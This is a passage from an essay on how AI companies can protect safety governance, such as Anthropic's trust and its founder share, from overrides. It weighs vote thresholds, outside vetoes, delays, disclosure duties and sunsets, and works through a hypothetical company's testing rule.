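These figures assume that everybody votes. If the threshold is a share of all outstanding votes and a fifth of the other votes aren't cast, the founders need about 62% of the other votes that are cast to reach 75%, and about 87% to reach 85%. If fewer than 70% of the other votes are cast, the founders can't reach 85% even with all of them. With a high threshold, an override can therefore fail because of indifference, which is common among small stockholders.

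The founders also hold Class A shares, very roughly an eighth of the company on the Financial Express figures. If those shares carried an eighth of the Class A votes, the founders' total would rise to about 56%, and they would need only about 43% of the remaining votes to reach 75%, or 66% to reach 85%. But Libnanews notes that the founders don't have to vote their own shares the same way as the founder share. Some of the holdings were also options, which carry no votes until exercised.

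### Which votes count at Anthropic

The 75% and 85% thresholds come from the combined vote in the older charter described in Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. They are a useful illustration, but the 2026 rules for the trust may differ. Anthropic gives Class F its majority only on general matters, and Libnanews notes that Class T, the trustees' share, has its own conditions for amendment. A majority of the general vote therefore does not by itself determine whether the trustees keep their power.

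thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, both Class F and Class E shares count toward the override, and outside investors can neither start nor block it. Stein-Perlman worried about Google and Amazon in 2024, but thezvi adds that they hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote, so those shares would give them little formal say.

If the rules require Class F and Class E to approve separately, it doesn't matter that the founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote. It is the only Class F share, so the founders' internal vote decides how the whole class votes. They would have the same veto if the share carried 5%.

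Class E would then be the remaining obstacle, and its strength would depend on how evenly employees had pledged their stock. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 early employees had made 60% of the pledges and that a simple majority of Class E was enough. The four founders and those 200 employees could end the trustees' power over the objections of the other 5,100. A higher threshold within Class E would help only if some of the large donors tended to disagree with the founders.

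The trustees are more secure under other readings of the documents. The LessWrong post by loops found that the September 2026 charter allowed conversion of Class T only with the trust's consent. If the final rules kept that condition and nothing in the trust agreement bypassed it, founders and employees could not remove the trustees against their will. The votes of the other share classes would matter only after the trustees had agreed to the override.

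### An investor protection that investors cannot use

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, he told them it couldn't. The failsafe, which Morley and colleagues had described the month before, gave investors one reason to believe him.

After the 2026 listing, investors who think the trustees are reckless have to persuade at least four founders, unless the founders are deadlocked. On thezvi's reading, they also need the employees' support. Even if Anthropic kept a combined vote of 75% or 85%, outside investors could only support or block the founders.

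A power to block the removal of trustees is no use against reckless ones, because it keeps them in office. It could protect careful trustees from founders who wanted to remove them, but investors are unlikely to vote to keep a delay in place when a rival is about to take the lead. They no longer have the part of the override that protected their money, and at best they keep a part that could protect the mission at their expense.

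A deadlock among the founders would change this, because the founder share is then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal with 80% of the Class A votes would have 80% of the total, enough to pass a combined threshold of 75%. Investors would briefly have the same power as if the founder share did not exist, though Libnanews mentions a quorum requirement.

Such deadlocks should be rare, because a group of seven can't split evenly unless someone abstains or leaves. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that the group excludes Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021. With him as an eighth member, the group could have split four to four, and outside investors would have had a somewhat better chance of deciding a close question.

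Anthropic can therefore no longer justify an override mainly as protection for outside investors. It can still argue that founders need a way to correct trustees who fail, or that an early design should not bind the company forever. Both arguments depend on trusting the founders more than the trustees. That trust may be reasonable while the founders who left OpenAI over its direction are in charge, but it is a weaker basis for a permanent rule because the remaining founders may change their minds.

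The balance will change again when the founder share ends. Once there have been too few eligible founders for 90 days, the company begins a 450-day period, after which it takes back the share without payment, according to Libnanews. One or two founders might direct the share during this process, which takes about a year and a half in total. Class E expires with the founder share, thezvi reports. Class A holders would then decide general questions and might regain a way to remove the trustees, depending on the conditions attached to Class T.

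A company that wants someone other than its stockholders to hold the override should choose that holder before it sells shares to the public. Legal 500 reports that the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, are in a Delaware court because they tried to add founder control seven years after listing. A stockholder has also challenged a share split that would help Mark Zuckerberg keep control of Meta. These suits make it harder for founders to take an override from stockholders later. Stockholders could also delay a change that improves a safeguard by challenging it in court.

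### What outside consent adds

All these votes measure how many people support a change, so a change can pass without a good reason. A charter can require a good reason by making the change depend on outside consent and stating what the outsider must examine. People inside the company propose the change, and it takes effect only if someone with no stake in the company agrees that the reason is valid. For example, Larkfield's charter might let the trustees and directors propose a waiver, but require an independent laboratory to confirm that the new model closes the flaw and that waiting would be more dangerous.

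Since the outsider can't start a change, anyone who wants to misuse the override has to win over both the insiders and the outsider. If insiders would propose a self-serving change 60% of the time when they had the chance, and the outsider would wrongly approve it 20% of the time, the change would go through 12% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. But some justified changes would fail too. If insiders would propose 90% of justified changes and the outsider would approve 80% of the proposals, 72% would go through.

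| Kind of change | With an insider vote alone | With outside consent as well |
|---|---|---|
| Self-serving | 60% | 12% |
| Justified | 90% | 72% |

Larkfield's directors and the officials who review their decision may not make mistakes independently. If the public and politicians become excited about winning an AI race, that excitement could influence both groups.

OpenAI has already agreed to let outsiders check one of its decisions, whether it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities. Under an earlier agreement, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so OpenAI could have gained a lot by declaring it early. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the agreement of October 2025 required an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration,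 but that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use.

### Attorneys general

OpenAI's main outside check comes from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charitable assets for the public. The 2025 terms require OpenAI to give them advance notice of important governance changes, so they can object before a change takes effect and go to court if necessary. An objection is weaker than a charter veto because a judge may make the final decision, but few companies would want to complete a large share sale while a state was suing to undo it.

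The best-known refusal by the attorneys general of California and Delaware came in 2025, when they kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control but let the company remove its cap on profits. They could judge each part of OpenAI's plan separately, which a single vote on the whole plan would not allow.

### A veto share held by a foundation

Some European companies give a similar role to a private foundation. In a steward-owned company, people who work in or close to the business hold the votes and cannot sell them for profit, while investors can receive a return without control. To keep later owners from undoing this, the company gives an independent foundation a veto share, often with 1% of the votes. The foundation has no say in ordinary business, but it can block a sale of the company or a change to the rules that separate control from profit.

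Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, adopted this structure in 2018. Its two owners gave up their right to sell the company or take its profits, and the Purpose Foundation received a share that lets it veto any reversal. Larkfield could similarly give a foundation a share whose only right is to veto changes to the ninety-day rule or to the trustees' power.

Veto shares can work at much larger companies. When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, it gave a special share to a separate company whose trustees were to protect Reuters' independence. One of their principles was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of a single interest, and Reuters' rules kept any one owner below 15%. In 2007, Thomson, a Canadian information company, offered to buy Reuters in a deal that would give the Thomson family about 53% of the combined business.

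The trustees approved the merger and kept their special share afterward. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters became too weak to survive on its own. He may well have been right, and he had no obvious financial reason to give way. But the decision shows that an outsider can accept a version of the argument AI companies make about competition, that a company has to stay strong to pursue its mission. An AI company's veto holder would hear that argument much more often, and usually with weaker evidence.

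### A state foundation authority

In Denmark, a state authority oversees the private foundations that own companies. Many large Danish companies belong wholly or partly to such foundations, each with a charter that states its purpose. A foundation's board can propose a change to the charter, but it normally needs the authority's consent. The authority can also remove board members in serious cases, so it can deal with guardians who fail without ending the safeguard.

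In 2007, the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg got official approval to change a rule requiring it to own more than half of the company's capital. Its stake could then fall below half as long as it kept a majority of the votes. Carlsberg could therefore sell many new shares in 2008 to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when an old rule limited how much money it could raise. In both the Danish case and OpenAI's, the authorities allowed the financial change and left a foundation in control. Denmark had a standing procedure for the approval, but OpenAI and the attorneys general had to work out much of the bargain as they went along.

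The Danish system is better suited to changes in the guardians' powers than to decisions about a particular AI model. A lawyer can compare a proposed charter with the old one, but it takes machine-learning researchers to decide whether thirty days of tests are enough. An authority that oversees breweries and shipping companies has little reason to employ them.

### Officials under pressure

Requiring outside consent protects a mission only to the extent that the person who gives it is willing to refuse. OpenAI can ask the attorneys general for looser terms, and Fried thinks it may. According to Fortune (2026), he also argues that the 2025 restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem of OpenAI's guardians. A company with much to gain can keep revising its request, and it needs only one approval. If an official has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each request, and the decisions are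 independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five requests is wrongly approved.

The attorneys general also have to supervise thousands of ordinary charities with limited staff. OpenAI can hire more lawyers for one negotiation than either office could spare for it, and it knows far more about its own models. The attorneys general made the nonprofit keep a safety committee, which partly addresses this. Its head, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the business's board. Transformer describes the two boards as otherwise virtually identical and says their members largely defer to Altman. If the attorneys general rely on the committee for technical advice, they are relying partly on the organisation they supervise.

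Politics can influence a refusal as easily as an approval. In 2002, the trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey put the company up for sale, and the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. The trust funds a school for children from poor families, and the school would have gained from a high price. But people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block a sale temporarily, and the trustees abandoned the plan.

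Fisher may have been right to protect the town, but protecting it was not clearly the trust's purpose. A future attorney general could block a sensible change at OpenAI because it threatened local jobs, or approve a harmful one because the state wanted a new data centre. Fried and Reiter also point out that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology. An official who doubts his own technical judgement may follow the political mood instead.

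### Who checks a private veto holder

A private foundation avoids elections, but someone has to choose its board and pay its staff. If Larkfield pays, the foundation has a reason to please Larkfield. If the foundation's directors choose their own successors, they are another group of guardians who answer only to themselves. A second foundation overseeing the first would have the same problem.

The founders can reduce the danger by giving the foundation only the right to refuse changes to the safeguard. If the foundation is captured and approves everything, the safeguard is protected only by whatever vote the insiders already needed. If it refuses everything, the safeguard has no working override. Both results are bad, but neither lets the foundation run Larkfield or weaken the safeguard by itself. A foundation that could also appoint directors or propose changes would do far more damage if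 it failed.

It also helps if the foundation holds similar shares in many companies and none of them provides much of its income. If it approved one bad change, it would then lose the trust of all the other companies. But AI companies may want a specialist, which would have few leading developers to serve. With only three clients, it would depend heavily on the income from each.

Denmark has the state supervise the foundation, which brings back the public official that a private veto holder was supposed to replace. Larkfield's founders could limit the official's role. The foundation would decide whether to approve a change, with help from technical experts, and the official would step in only if the foundation's directors had a conflict of interest or ignored the test in the charter. An attorney general's office is much better equipped to find an undisclosed payment than to decide whether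 a model is safe.

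## Delays, disclosure duties and sunset reviews

An outside body that has to consent to an override may give in to the company or to the political mood. Founders can add conditions that depend less on one person's willingness to refuse, such as a delay, a requirement that the company announce the override in advance, or a date when the override expires.

### Two votes with a wait between them

Finland protects its constitution with a delay. Under section 73, a simple majority of Parliament can only provisionally approve an amendment, which then waits until after the next general election. The new Parliament can adopt it, without material changes, by two thirds of the votes cast. Elections normally come every four years, so the wait can range from a few months to nearly four years.

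As an exception, the sitting Parliament can declare a proposal urgent by five sixths of the votes cast and then adopt it by two thirds. The same procedure covers laws that depart from the constitution in a limited way. In July 2024, Parliament used it for a temporary law that let border guards turn away asylum seekers if a foreign state was using migration to put pressure on Finland. The vote was 167 to 31, two votes above the five-sixths threshold of 165.

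Larkfield's charter could likewise make stockholders vote twice on the same text, six months apart, before they suspend the ninety-day rule. The wait would reduce their gain from suspending it. In the earlier example, race pressure raised the value of a rushed launch to the stockholders from 4 to 12. After six months, the customers they hoped to keep from the rival have either stayed or left. The launch is worth 4 again, so the stockholders won't give up 5 for it.

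Making the override more burdensome could not achieve this without also blocking the hospital fix. A delay also blocks the fix, which is worth 10 today but may be worth very little once criminals have had six months to use the flaw. A change survives the delay if the reason for it lasts. For example, if the only qualified laboratory has closed, the rule will be just as unworkable in six months as it is now. Delay therefore suits amendments to a rule, and the ending of a safeguard, much better than it suits a waiver for one model.

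Companies would also lose part of what makes the Finnish system work. In Finland, an election lets voters replace the people who cast the second vote. At Anthropic, the same founders would direct the founder share in both votes. Public stockholders do change, but those who buy during the wait may be funds betting that the override will pass.

Stockholders could also game the procedure by passing the first vote every January as a precaution, so that they always have a half-finished override ready for the next race. The charter could prevent this by voiding the first vote if the second doesn't take place within, say, thirty days after the waiting period ends.

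Delay is most problematic when the guardians themselves have failed, because it leaves them in charge for six more months. Guardians who elect most of the directors could use that time to replace directors who support the override. A standstill would help by barring them from changing the board during the wait, while still letting them block releases.

The staggered terms that KSL describes would slow a takeover of the board but not a vote on the trustees' own share. At Anthropic, these terms begin once the founder share ends.

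### How much AI changes during a delay

Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. METR's measurements since 2019 give a slower average of about seven months. If the doubling time is *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a delay of *t* months.

| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
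|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Four years, a full Finnish parliament | 4,096 times | About 116 times |

The last row is arithmetic rather than a forecast, since nobody knows whether either trend will hold for four years. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, and METR considers its own measurements above sixteen hours unreliable. But even under the slower trend, if stockholders vote twice, a year apart, the technology will be quite different by the second vote.

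A delay can make an override pointless, because an emergency that justified it in March may be over by September. It can also make an override more dangerous than it first looked. Suppose Larkfield's stockholders vote to cut the tests from ninety days to thirty because current models can work alone for only two days at a time. If the second vote comes a year later, the best models will be able to work alone for sixteen days on the faster trend, and stockholders will be voting on the same text even though the original reason for it no longer holds.

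Finland forbids material changes between the two votes so that nobody can quietly add something new. An AI company might let stockholders narrow the proposal at the second vote but not widen it. The trustees could also publish new test results before that vote.

For a rule like Larkfield's, which requires ninety days of tests, an override should take at least ninety days. Suppose a model has had thirty days of tests and needs sixty more. If the override takes thirty days, stockholders can use it to launch thirty days early. If it takes ninety days or longer, the tests on the model that prompted it will always finish first, so stockholders would have no reason to use it just to speed up one launch. When trustees can block a model indefinitely, the rule doesn't set a minimum delay. Six months is then a compromise between a delay long enough to outlast a race and one short enough to keep the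 evidence current.

### Loosening slowly and tightening at once

Under British rules for online gambling, a customer who lowers their deposit limit gets the new limit straight away, but one who raises it has to wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the request. The rule is based on the assumption that people are more likely to regret raising a limit than lowering one, much as Amador and colleagues assumed about their saver.

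The case for copying this at an AI company is that a wrongly delayed release can be easier to correct than a wrong release. If Larkfield wrongly holds a model back today, it can release it next month, but it may be unable to recall a model that customers run on their own machines. So trustees could lengthen the tests immediately, while anyone who wanted to shorten them would have to wait.

It is often unclear whether a change tightens the rule. Replacing one laboratory with another, for example, might make the tests harder for some models and easier for others. A workable definition is that a change tightens the rule only if every release allowed under the new rule was also allowed under the old one. Replacing the laboratory does not meet that definition, so it would have to wait. Switching to "stricter" trustees would also have to wait, because nobody can say in advance what they will allow.

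Tightening restrictions can also be unsafe. If the trustees had lengthened the tests to 180 days, the hospital fix would have been delayed twice as long. Reckless trustees could also misuse a power to tighten restrictions instantly. The charter could make a new restriction lapse after ninety days unless the outside body confirmed it. This would give trustees time to respond to a danger without letting them shut down the company on their own authority.

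### Changes that nobody announced

A delay is of little use if nobody outside the company knows it has started. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. For about fifteen months, anyone comparing AI companies by legal form could easily have misclassified xAI. During that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, so an announcement would have been embarrassing.

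Embarrassment might not have stopped the change, because xAI had no guardians who could object. Disclosure protects a safeguard only if someone who learns of the threat can act on it, for example by voting, suing, regulating or taking their business elsewhere.

At Anthropic, the safeguard stayed in place but outsiders couldn't read its terms. When Stein-Perlman wrote *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he could list only three public sources about the trust. The charter was also awkward to find, and Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, cites it from a shared online folder. The trust agreement stayed unpublished for at least three years after Anthropic announced the trust, and loops noted that the trust did not have to make public filings about it. Four weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich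 mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque.

Meta shows that a company can publish such a document. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, is funded through a trust. An amendment from the Oversight Board (2023) gives the dates of the original agreement, October 2019, and of three amendments in 2020. Under its terms, the individual trustees can change the agreement with the consent of both Meta and a professional trust company. The later version from the Oversight Board (2026) sets out the trustees' powers clause by clause, including the power to vote. Publication does not make these trustees independent, since Meta can refuse any amendment, but it does let the public see that Meta has this power.

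Anthropic's listing made some of the missing details public. Two days after trading began, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that ending the trust would take the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among stockholders with voting rights. If that is right, a single founder can block the end of the trust, whereas a bare majority of founders decides how the founder share votes on ordinary matters. The override would be harder to use than it appeared from the accounts that mention only "the founders and employees".

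The requirement for a stockholder majority is harder to interpret. If the founder share counts towards it with its usual 50.1%, seven founders voting together would supply the majority themselves. But the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita told NPR that the risk was founders and employees allying against the trustees, which suggests that the employees' votes matter. Outsiders could not have debated this a year earlier because the relevant details were still secret.

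### What US rules require of a listed company

A private company can change its charter with little publicity, but a listed one has to follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. If public stockholders have a vote, the company must send them a proxy statement explaining what they are voting on. For a charter amendment, the statement must include the reasons for the change and its general effect. The company normally files a preliminary version at least ten days before it sends the final one, and Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of the meeting. Together, these rules delay the vote by about three weeks.

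Other changes call for a short report called Form 8-K, which is due within four business days after the event.

| Change | What the company has to disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment on which public stockholders vote | The text, the reasons and the general effect | Before the vote |
| Charter amendment that no proxy or similar statement has described | The amendment and its date | Within four business days afterwards |
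| Material change to the rights of publicly traded shares | The general effect on holders | Within four business days afterwards |
| A director's removal or resignation | The departure, and in some cases the circumstances | Within four business days afterwards |
| A trustee's removal, or a change to the trust agreement | It depends on the agreement and on how much it matters to investors | No deadline written for such cases |

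The disclosure rules therefore offer the least protection when an override could happen fastest. If public stockholders had no vote on ending the trustees' special share, the company would not owe them a proxy statement, and they might learn of the decision only after it had taken effect. An 8-K filed four days later, even if accurate, would come too late for them to try to stop it.

It is less clear whether the rules cover a trust agreement. A company that registers shares has to file its charter, the documents that define stockholders' rights, any voting trust agreements and its material contracts. A purpose trust that holds one special share is not a typical voting trust, in which stockholders transfer their shares to a trustee who votes for them. The agreement is more likely to count as a material contract, because it governs the people who choose most of the board. But a company generally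 has to file only contracts to which it is a party or in which it has a beneficial interest. If the company created the trust, it probably is a party, and it would also have to report any material amendment within four business days. Founders who wanted to keep the terms private could try to draft the agreement between themselves and the trustees, without making the company a party.

The rule that makes large stockholders disclose their plans would not normally fill this gap. It covers holders of more than 5% of a registered class of voting stock, and a special share that never trades is unlikely to belong to a registered class.

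Companies can publish more than the law requires. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years, but it doesn't require a public report. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is public, comes with a promise of yearly editions, and ends with a commentary by the trustees. An annual commentary gives trustees a regular chance to speak up, but it would give poor warning of an override in February if the next report came out in the autumn.

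### Reasons that outsiders can check

A duty to give reasons achieves little if vague reasons satisfy it. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the reason they gave was so general that it explained almost nothing. Three years later, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the precise dynamics of the dismissal were still contested.

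Securities law has a better model in its rules on director resignations. If a director resigns over a disagreement that the company's executives know about, the company must describe the disagreement, and the director can submit a letter, which the company must file. Founders could extend the same right to trustees. Larkfield's charter might require the company to publish an override request fourteen days before any vote. The request would name the rule and the model, set out the evidence, and disclose who would profit. The trustees' reply would appear beside it, at the same length if they wished.

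Some of the evidence, such as instructions for breaking into a hospital network, may be too dangerous to publish. An independent laboratory could receive the details and publish only its conclusion. The company would have an incentive to call everything dangerous, so the laboratory should decide what to withhold.

Publicity has two other weaknesses. Stockholders may read an honest explanation of a reckless launch and still vote for it, and executives who persuade the trustees privately never have to file a request. Larkfield could partly address private pressure by logging every request to the trustees for an exception, including withdrawn ones, and publishing the log twice a year. Some conversations would still go unlogged, but a trustee who resigned could point out what the log omitted, and that might make executives more careful.

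The conditions in OpenAI's safety framework, which include a public acknowledgement, apply only to OpenAI's own use of its exit clause, so they would not cover any of this.

### Who benefits if nobody acts

A sunset could apply to the safeguard or to the override, and what happens when the date arrives depends on the default.

| What has the date | It lapses unless somebody renews it | It continues unless somebody ends it |
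|---|---|---|
| The safeguard | If nobody acts, the trustees lose their power | If nobody acts, the trustees stay |
| The override | If nobody acts, stockholders can no longer remove the trustees | If nobody acts, stockholders keep the option |

The default matters most when the threshold is high. At 85%, a group with just over 15% of the votes can block the motion, which preserves the trustees' power if the motion was to end it but ends their power if the motion was to renew it.

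The United States once had a safeguard against its own government that expired every five years unless Congress renewed it. A 1978 law created a procedure for appointing an outside prosecutor, later known as an independent counsel, to investigate senior officials. The law lapsed in 1992, after a long investigation of the Iran–Contra affair had angered many Republicans. Congress revived it in 1994 but let it expire in 1999, after Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton had angered many Democrats.

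By then many lawyers thought that independent counsels had too much money and too little supervision, so the lapse may have been a sensible correction. But it also shows that guardians who depend on renewal are vulnerable. They make enemies by doing their job, and those enemies can remove them by letting their mandate expire. Guardians may also spend their last year or two avoiding trouble as the renewal date approaches. For an AI company, a scheduled review that leaves the trustees in place by default seems safer.

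A sunset could instead apply to the override. Founders who distrust a new design could keep the power to end it for five years, then lose that power once the trustees had a track record. Anthropic's original failsafe moved in this direction by raising the supermajority needed to use it over time. A sunset would go further and end the override altogether. The company would then need another remedy for trustees who failed later, such as a court's power to remove them individually.

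A temporary override also needs a limit on renewals. Finland's border law was to last one year, but Parliament later extended it to the end of 2026. If each renewal is easier than the original decision, a suspension can become permanent through repeated renewals. Larkfield could require the same votes and delay for each renewal as for the original decision, along with a new set of reasons.

### The evidence from dual-class shares

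The best data on corporate sunsets come from companies with dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other investors. Scholars and investors have long debated whether this advantage should expire.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that founders' extra voting power should expire. A founder's vision may be worth a lot when a company lists, but it tends to matter less as the market changes and the founder ages. Founders can also sell most of their shares while keeping control, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. One example is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties during a court case about his mental capacity. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that unequal votes end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless stockholders with no ties to the founder agree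 to extend them. Their argument is mainly about incentives, so it needs support from data.

Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018) on his staff's study of 157 companies that had listed with dual-class shares over the previous fifteen years. Nearly half had given insiders extra votes permanently. Seven or more years after listing, those companies traded at a significant discount to the ones with sunset provisions. A small group that had dropped their dual-class structures also rose in value. The seven-year comparison rests on far fewer than 157 companies, because it can include only those that had listed by about 2011.

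*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared American dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of shares. On average, the dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but this premium faded and became a discount roughly six to nine years later. The pattern fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's account quite well.

In *The Problem of Sunsets*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2019) question sunsets that end a founder's control on a fixed date. They object that nobody can know at the time of a listing whether that control will stop being useful after seven years or twenty. Few companies had adopted a fixed-date sunset, so there was little direct evidence about how one works, and companies that choose to have a sunset may be better run anyway. As the date approaches, a founder may also make decisions to protect their own position rather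 than the company. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon see more merit in sunsets that depend on events, such as the founder's departure or the sale of most of the founder's shares.

Their criticism weakens Jackson's comparison more than it weakens the study by Cremers and colleagues, which follows companies over time. But matching can't remove every difference between companies, and neither study shows what would have happened to the same company under another rule.

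At Anthropic, this evidence applies more naturally to the founders than to the trustees. The founders have far more of the votes than of the shares, the kind of gap that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel. The founders' special share depends on how many of them remain, which is closer to the event-based design. As Legal 500 points out, it has no time-based sunset. Under Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal, the other stockholders would also vote on it in 2036 or 2041.

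Such a vote might benefit investors but harm the mission, because ending the founder share could also make it easier to remove the trustees. A sunset on the founders' control should therefore include separate protection for the trustees.

The studies are much weaker evidence on whether a trust should expire. They measure share prices, which trustees may rightly lower by holding back a dangerous model. Trustees without shares also can't sell a stake while keeping control. A founder's special insight may fade over ten years, but the danger from AI models may grow, which is why Morley and colleagues expected the need for commitment to increase. The general lesson that control arrangements work less well over time probably still applies to trusts, but it supports regular reviews of the trustees rather than a date on which their power ends.

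### A request to suspend a veto

A company could combine these designs. The following rules for Larkfield leave single waivers with the trustees and make it much harder for stockholders to go over their heads:

- The trustees can waive the ninety-day rule for one model at once if an independent laboratory confirms that waiting would expose the public to more harm. Lost sales and competition don't count as harm.
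- Stockholders can suspend the trustees' veto with 75% of the votes, twice, six months apart, and the consent of an outside foundation.
- Five sixths of the votes can make a suspension take effect at once, but only if the foundation agrees that the laboratory's test for a waiver is met.
- Larkfield publishes every request fourteen days before a vote, with reasons and the trustees' reply. It also publishes every waiver.
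- A suspension covers one named model. The veto returns after sixty days, and the trustees can then order the company to withdraw the model.
- The trustees' power continues unless somebody ends it. The stockholders' power to suspend the veto expires after ten years unless the trustees and the foundation renew it.

Anthropic could not adopt these rules without giving its trustees a new power, since they act mainly by electing and removing directors.

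Suppose a rival releases a stronger model than anything Larkfield sells, and Larkfield's next model has had thirty days of tests. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps asked whether AI companies would start to rethink their guardrails under this sort of competition. Larkfield's executives rethink theirs, and on day 1 they ask the trustees to allow the model's release. The trustees refuse, and Larkfield publishes a request for an urgent suspension.

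The executives give two reasons. Larkfield is losing $20 million a day in sales, and criminals are using the rival's model to find flaws in hospital software, which Larkfield's model could help hospitals find first. The rules exclude lost sales as a reason, and the laboratory spends the next nine days on the hospitals.

It begins by checking whether the rival's model is as good as people say. NPR reports that Sam Altman told a conference in November 2026 that AI companies were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war", and a company that can't see its rivals' work clearly may overrate them. In this case the executives are right about the rival, because Larkfield's model also finds most of the same flaws. But in a fifth of attempts it goes on to write working attack code, so a public release would help the criminals too.

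On day 10, the laboratory concludes that a general release fails the test but a release to hospital security teams passes it. The trustees change their minds about those teams and grant a waiver for them alone. Larkfield publishes the waiver the same day.

The stockholders still want a general release. On day 15, 88% of the votes, more than five sixths, support an urgent suspension. The foundation reads the laboratory's findings and refuses consent. The vote counts as the first of the two ordinary votes, so the second can't take place until about day 195.

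By day 60 the model has completed its ninety days of tests. If the engineers have fixed the problem with attack code, it goes on sale and nobody needs the suspension. If they haven't, the trustees can keep blocking it, and the stockholders can return in the winter to vote, though the model will probably be out of date by then. With an unrestricted override and ten days' notice of a meeting, Larkfield could have launched on about day 11. The design has cost it 49 days of sales, or about $980 million.

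Suppose instead that the laboratory finds that the model reliably refuses to write attacks, and that hospitals need it urgently. The trustees should then approve a general release on day 10. If they refuse out of stubbornness, the stockholders can overrule them on day 15 with the foundation's consent, 45 days before the tests would have ended. The override thus corrects the trustees' failure when outsiders can verify it.

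It would not help executives who are right about something nobody can verify, such as that losing customers to a careless rival now will make AI more dangerous in three years. Larkfield's founders would have to accept that drawback when they wrote the rules.

The design also relies heavily on one laboratory, which has only nine days. Larkfield could wear the laboratory down by filing a new urgent request with slightly different evidence after every release by a rival. The founders could allow only one urgent request per model and let the laboratory refuse a request if evidence is missing or late.
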